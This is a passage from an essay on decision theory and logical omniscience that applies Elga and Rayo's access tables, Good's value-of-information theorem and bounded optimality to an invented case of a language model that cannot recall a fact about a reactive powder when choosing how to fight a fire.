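### One set of probabilities for each condition

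They begin with a case that the standard theory gets wrong. Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. He can look at the note, which takes a tiny effort, or answer without looking. Obviously he may look. But the standard theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and the solution to a logic problem is a logical truth. The theory therefore implies that Watson is already certain of the answer and that looking would be wasted effort.

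A simple repair is to let Watson's credences, or degrees of belief, violate the laws of probability. Elga and Rayo object that this allows too much, since Watson could then be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. It also makes expected value hard to calculate. Suppose a pianist can press a key with the ring finger of her left hand, which is the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If her credences are inconsistent, the act could have a different expected value under each description, and a theorist would need a principled way to choose between them. A model with a single inconsistent set of credences would have the same problem with the two orders of the sentence about Corlite.

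Elga and Rayo instead give each row of the access table its own consistent set of credences. An agent should maximise expected utility using the probabilities in the row for its current condition. If the table has only one row, this is the ordinary rule.

Each row must also be locally coherent, a logical standard that applies only to the sentences the agent is attending to in that condition. If it is attending to A and to B, its credence in "not A" must be 1 minus its credence in A. Its credence in "A and B" cannot exceed its credence in either one. Its credence in "A or B" must equal the sum of its credences in A and in B, minus its credence in "A and B". An agent can therefore respect each simple logical step in some row of its table without seeing at once where a long chain of steps leads.

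Even local coherence is demanding. Elga and Rayo give an example, which they credit to Sinan Dogramaci, of a poker player who thinks the next card has a 4/52 chance of being an ace, a 13/52 chance of being a heart, and a 1/52 chance of being both. Local coherence requires the player to have a credence of exactly 16/52 that the card is an ace or a heart, but Elga and Rayo admit that we would often excuse a player who had a different credence.

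Local coherence is not a problem for the Corlite model in version one. The row for a fire beside the drums lacks a plain fact about what the drums contain, but it can still be coherent without that fact. For the same reason, Bjerring and Tang's objection that each row still contains every consequence of its premises and rules matters more for version two.

### Choosing what to think about

In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, an associate of Moriarty's offers Watson a bet on a complicated sentence about the weather. The bet costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, because one half is true only if it is sunny and the other half only if it is windy and not sunny. At first sight, Watson thinks it might well be true.

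Watson can accept the bet, decline it, or think it over. Thinking it over covers several options, since he could attend to one part of the sentence, another part, or a childhood memory. Elga and Rayo judge all of these by expected utility. Suppose Watson gives the sentence an even chance of being true and cares only about the money. Accepting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × £100 − £5 = £45. If he first works out whether the sentence is true, he will accept the bet only when it is, which has an expected value of 0.5 × £95 = £47.50. Thinking is therefore worth up to £2.50 to him.

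Each time he attends to a part of the sentence, he learns some logical information about it and updates every row of his table. After enough steps, the sentence has a probability of zero in every row, and he declines.

For Elga and Rayo, this rule is again a standard for judging choices and not a method that Watson follows. It has to be, because it assigns a value to attending to a sentence that Watson isn't yet attending to. This matters for version one, where the most useful thing the model could do is think about Corlite, but it can't single out that option without already having the name. It can only choose something vaguer, something like listing powders that might be in the drums.

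They also acknowledge a regress, which they leave for further work. Deciding whether to deliberate takes some deliberation, which also requires effort, so at some point an agent has to pick an option without weighing the effort of picking.

### Egan's comments

Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, agrees about Watson but thinks the theory still requires too much. Its test of logical competence is pass or fail, and he says everybody he knows would fail it, so he would prefer a test that allows for degrees. He also finds it very demanding that the agent must update every row after each logical insight. Updating the row in use is enough to explain how Watson sees through the bet.

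The point about updating applies even more strongly to language models. If a model works something out in its thinking, the conclusion becomes part of that conversation's text, but the weights don't change. In the next conversation, the model has to work it out again. Models whose weights stay fixed in use would therefore all fail a requirement to update every row, however well they reason.

Egan shares the worry that access tables may only redescribe behaviour. He thinks it becomes more pressing if values also vary between rows, as Elga and Rayo suggest.

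His most important point is about choices that leave out information the person ought to use. He imagines working on his comments after promising to collect the children from school. If the promise doesn't come to mind, working on the comments may maximise expected utility given the information he is using, but he ought to be using the promise as well.

Elga and Rayo do not explicitly respond to these comments in their text of April 2021, three months later. In one note they concede that a more general model would probably not update every row, and in another they repeat their earlier answer about how finely to divide the conditions.

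The theory does allow a partial reply to the school case. Before starting work, the parent could have asked whether he was forgetting anything, and the rule of expected utility applies to that option too. If he had some reason to suspect a forgotten promise, he was wrong not to check. If his credences then made a forgotten promise very unlikely, the theory implies he did nothing wrong at any point. Version one of the Corlite case raises the same difficulty, which is easier to see with numbers.

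### The Corlite fire in numbers

Suppose that using water is worth 10 if the powder is inert and −1,000 if it reacts, and that foam is worth 6 either way. These values are invented, like the case. In version one, the row for a fire beside an unnamed powder gives a credence of 0.001 that the powder reacts with water. The expected values are then:

- Water at once: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 8.99.
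- Foam at once: 6.
- Identifying the powder for certain and then choosing: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 6 = 9.996.

Identifying the powder raises the expected payoff by 1.006. It changes the answer only in the one case in a thousand where the powder reacts, and there it raises the payoff from −1,000 to 6. If thinking identifies the powder half the time and otherwise reveals nothing, it raises the expected payoff by about 0.5. The model should think first only if the delay lowers the expected payoff by less than that.

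I. J. Good's 1967 theorem explains why the gain is never negative when learning uses no resources. Whatever the agent learns, the option it then prefers is at least as good, by its new credences, as the one it would have chosen without learning anything. This holds for every possible result, so it also holds on average, and the average gain is positive whenever some possible result would change the agent's choice. If learning uses resources, it is worthwhile when the gain exceeds their value. Torsell identifies forerunners of the theorem in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

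Good was writing about new evidence, but the same calculation works for recall. The calculation only requires the result of thinking to be uncertain relative to the row for the fire, which it is. However, the theorem assumes that making an observation does not affect what the choice depends on, whereas a fire can spread while a model writes. It also assumes that the agent updates correctly on whatever it learns, and a model may treat a fact it has invented as a memory.

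### When a low credence is a mistake

A credence of 0.001 can be reasonable even though the model has learned what is in the drums. Suppose that one in a thousand of the fires it cannot tell apart from this one involves a reactive powder. Over a thousand such fires, always answering "water" is worth 999 × 10 − 1,000, or 8,990, and always answering "foam" is worth 6,000. "Water" loses 1,000 at Site 7, but the stored fact does not change these totals, because the model cannot use it to pick out that fire from the others.

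Now suppose that one such fire in fifty involves a reactive powder. Water is then worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or −10.2, while foam is still worth 6. Identification is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 6, or 9.92, which is 3.92 more than foam, the best immediate answer. Water and foam are equally good when the rate is about 0.004, since 10 − 1,010 × 0.004 is close to 6.

If the model's credence stays at 0.001 when the true rate is 0.02, it makes two mistakes. It answers "water", which averages 16.2 less per fire than foam. It also undervalues thinking. By its own credences, identifying the powder is worth 1.006 per fire, but for a model that would otherwise answer "water" it is actually worth 20.12, the difference between 9.92 and −10.2. If the model identified the powder only when the delay reduced its payoff by no more than 1.006, it would skip identifications worth about twenty times that much.

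The rate therefore depends heavily on which fires count as similar. The relevant fires are those the model cannot distinguish from this one using the user's message and whatever knowledge the message makes accessible. All fires beside the blue drums at Site 7 involve Corlite, so the rate among them is 1, but the model cannot pick out that group when it reads the message. If it could use the fact that industrial sites often keep dangerous powders in marked drums, for example, the relevant rate would be the one for fires beside marked drums at industrial sites.

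At a rate of 0.02, the best immediate answer is now foam, so thinking is useful only if it can show that the powder is harmless. If it identifies every kind of powder half the time, it adds 1.96. In version one, though, thinking is more likely to work as an alarm, in which the model lists dangerous powders and recalls where each is kept. Suppose the alarm goes off for half of the reactive powders and for no harmless ones. When it doesn't go off, the chance that the powder reacts is still 1 in 99, which is too high for water, so the model answers "foam" either way and gains nothing by thinking. The alarm would have to catch about 80 per cent of reactive powders for water to be the better choice when it doesn't go off.

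### Judging a program instead of one answer

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian distinguish several standards for an agent that has to compute its choices. A perfectly rational agent always acts to maximise expected utility given the information it has acquired. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because computation takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the act that would have been best when it started deliberating. They note that a chess program could meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

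Good proposed a third standard in 1971, which he called type II rationality. It requires an agent to maximise expected utility while taking into account the time and effort spent deliberating. Russell and Subramanian read this as requiring the agent to find the best way to deliberate about each decision, and object that finding it may take more computation than the decision itself. Their objection is close to the regress that Elga and Rayo acknowledge.

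Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to the agent's program. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the agent's environment. This stops the regress because the designer compares programs in advance and the agent only has to run one. They compare this to the shift in ethics from judging individual acts to judging general policies. Type II rationality and bounded optimality coincide when an agent faces only one decision in one situation.

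Here the program can be a rule for responding to any message about a fire beside an unnamed powder. The table gives the average value per fire, before subtracting the loss from delay.

| Policy | 1 fire in 1,000 involves a reactive powder | 1 fire in 50 involves a reactive powder |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "water" at once | 8.99 | −10.2 |
| Answer "foam" at once | 6 | 6 |
| Think first, and identify the powder half the time whatever it is | 9.493 | 7.96 |
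| Think first, and notice half of the reactive powders | 9.493 | 6 |
| Ask the user what the powder is, and get a correct answer | 9.996 | 9.92 |

In the rows for thinking, the model gives the better immediate answer when thinking finds nothing. Suppose that any delay lowers the value of the result by 1. At the lower rate, asking is worth 8.996, almost the same as answering "water" at once, and thinking is not worth the delay. At the higher rate, asking is worth 8.92 and is clearly the best policy. A good program would therefore ask only about the riskier kind of fire, as long as the message shows which kind it is.

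The model cannot use the stored fact about the drums in its immediate answer, but known recovery rates can inform the policy. Developers can measure these rates by testing a model on facts they know it has learned in one direction. Calderon and colleagues found rates of 40 to 65 per cent for encoded facts. At those rates, thinking would add 0.4 to 0.65 in the lower-risk case, though results for Wikipedia facts are only a rough guide to facts about powders.

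Thinking for longer is not always better. In the filler experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash did better on one set of questions as the filler grew to 2,048 tokens, but its performance fell at 4,096 and at each longer length they tried. A sensible policy therefore needs to specify both when a model should start thinking and when it should stop.

Thinking can also falsely reassure the model. Suppose reactive fires occur at a rate of 0.02 and thinking correctly identifies half of all powders, which adds 1.96. Suppose also that in one reactive fire in ten, thinking produces the name of a harmless powder and the model believes it. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,006, or about 2.01, which is more than the gain. The result does not contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that knew its own error rate would have discounted the reassurance and stayed with foam.

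Checking recalled facts helps. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a policy that kept only attempts in which the model recalled facts and a checker with web search found them all correct. Accuracy rose from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent on one set of questions and from 56.9 to 59.8 per cent on the other. A model that can search could also look up the drums directly. A search for "blue drums at Site 7" finds the sentence about Corlite whether it names the drums or Corlite first, and models are good at reversing a fact once it is in the prompt.

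### The answer, the policy and the training

Using these numbers, we can separately evaluate the model's answer, the policy for thinking, and the training that left the fact inaccessible.

By Elga and Rayo's rule, "water" is the right answer if the model's credence is 0.001, and that credence is sound if it matches the rate in similar cases. The fire still ends in disaster, but a right choice can end badly, as Alice's gift of a bus ticket to the runaway did. If the rate is 0.02, the answer was a mistake, and the model could have avoided it without the fact about Site 7 by choosing foam based on the rate alone.

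The policy should be judged across all the messages it covers. If asking or thinking would have been worth the delay, we should criticize the user who ruled it out, or the developer who let the user's demand override a safer policy. If the user cannot wait, the program can still take high stakes into account. For example, it could recommend foam whenever water might be disastrous, the powder is unknown, and the risk is above 0.004.

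The verdict on the training depends on how often people need the fact in the direction the model lacks. If the model had learned the fact in both directions, it would have identified the powder immediately, whereas thinking and asking take time on every occasion. Schwarz mentions poor indexing as one reason an agent may fail to retrieve information it has, and in version one, training produced an index that works only by name. Developers have known since 2023 that this happens, and reverse training is a remedy.

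Bounded optimality fits this verdict well if we treat the weights as the program. The same architecture could run weights that store the fact in both directions, so the one-way weights are not the best available unless storing the second direction would displace something more useful. Version two is less clear because one successful remedy, looping the layers, changes the machine, which Russell and Subramanian treat as given.

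The answer, the policy and the training can be judged differently. At a rate of 0.001 and a delay cost of 1, the answer and the policy of answering at once are both right, and only the training is open to criticism. At a rate of 0.02, a model that always answers "foam" gives the right answer, but its policy is poor because asking would have been worth 2.92 more.

### Whether the evidence question still matters

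Someone could object that these verdicts make it unimportant whether the fact the model failed to reach was part of its evidence. Without settling that, we can say that the answer was the best one given what the model could reach, that the user should have allowed time for a question, and that the developers should have trained the fact in both directions.

This is largely true for a developer choosing a policy. The developer relies on their own evidence, which includes measured recovery rates and perhaps the training documents, and does not need to decide what the model's evidence is.

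But the views still differ on the answer itself. If the model's evidence is everything it knows, foam was the better answer even at a rate of 0.001, because water was worth about −1,000 on that evidence. If its evidence is what it could access in that condition, water was better by 2.99.

They also differ on how much delay was worth accepting. Judged by what the model could reach, a 50% chance of identifying the powder was worth about 0.5. Judged by everything it knows, identifying the powder gives it no new information, just as Watson's note would give a standard agent none. But if the model would have answered "water" without thinking first, a 50% chance of switching it to foam was worth half of 1,006, or 503. The model could not have acted on that figure, but a critic who accepts this view would say it should have taken far longer.

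Anyone who counts information within reasonable reach as evidence must decide whether a name recalled half the time qualifies, and either answer looks arbitrary. An expected-value calculation avoids this problem by using the probability of recall directly.

The disagreement would affect how people compare models. A second model that never read anything about Corlite might also answer "water". If evidence is everything a model knows, only the first model chose badly, and its developers could have made its choice correct by deleting the documents about Corlite. If evidence is whatever a model can reach, both models chose equally well, and developers could excuse a bad answer by training the model on facts in one direction only or by not letting it think. To remove these incentives, people using either standard would also need the training verdict.

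Elga and Rayo's rule cannot settle the matter alone, because it takes the credences in a row as given. If the credence in the row is 0.001 when the rate among similar cases is 0.02, the rule still recommends water. To criticise that credence, we need an account of what information it should reflect, which raises the question about evidence again, now limited to information the agent can access.
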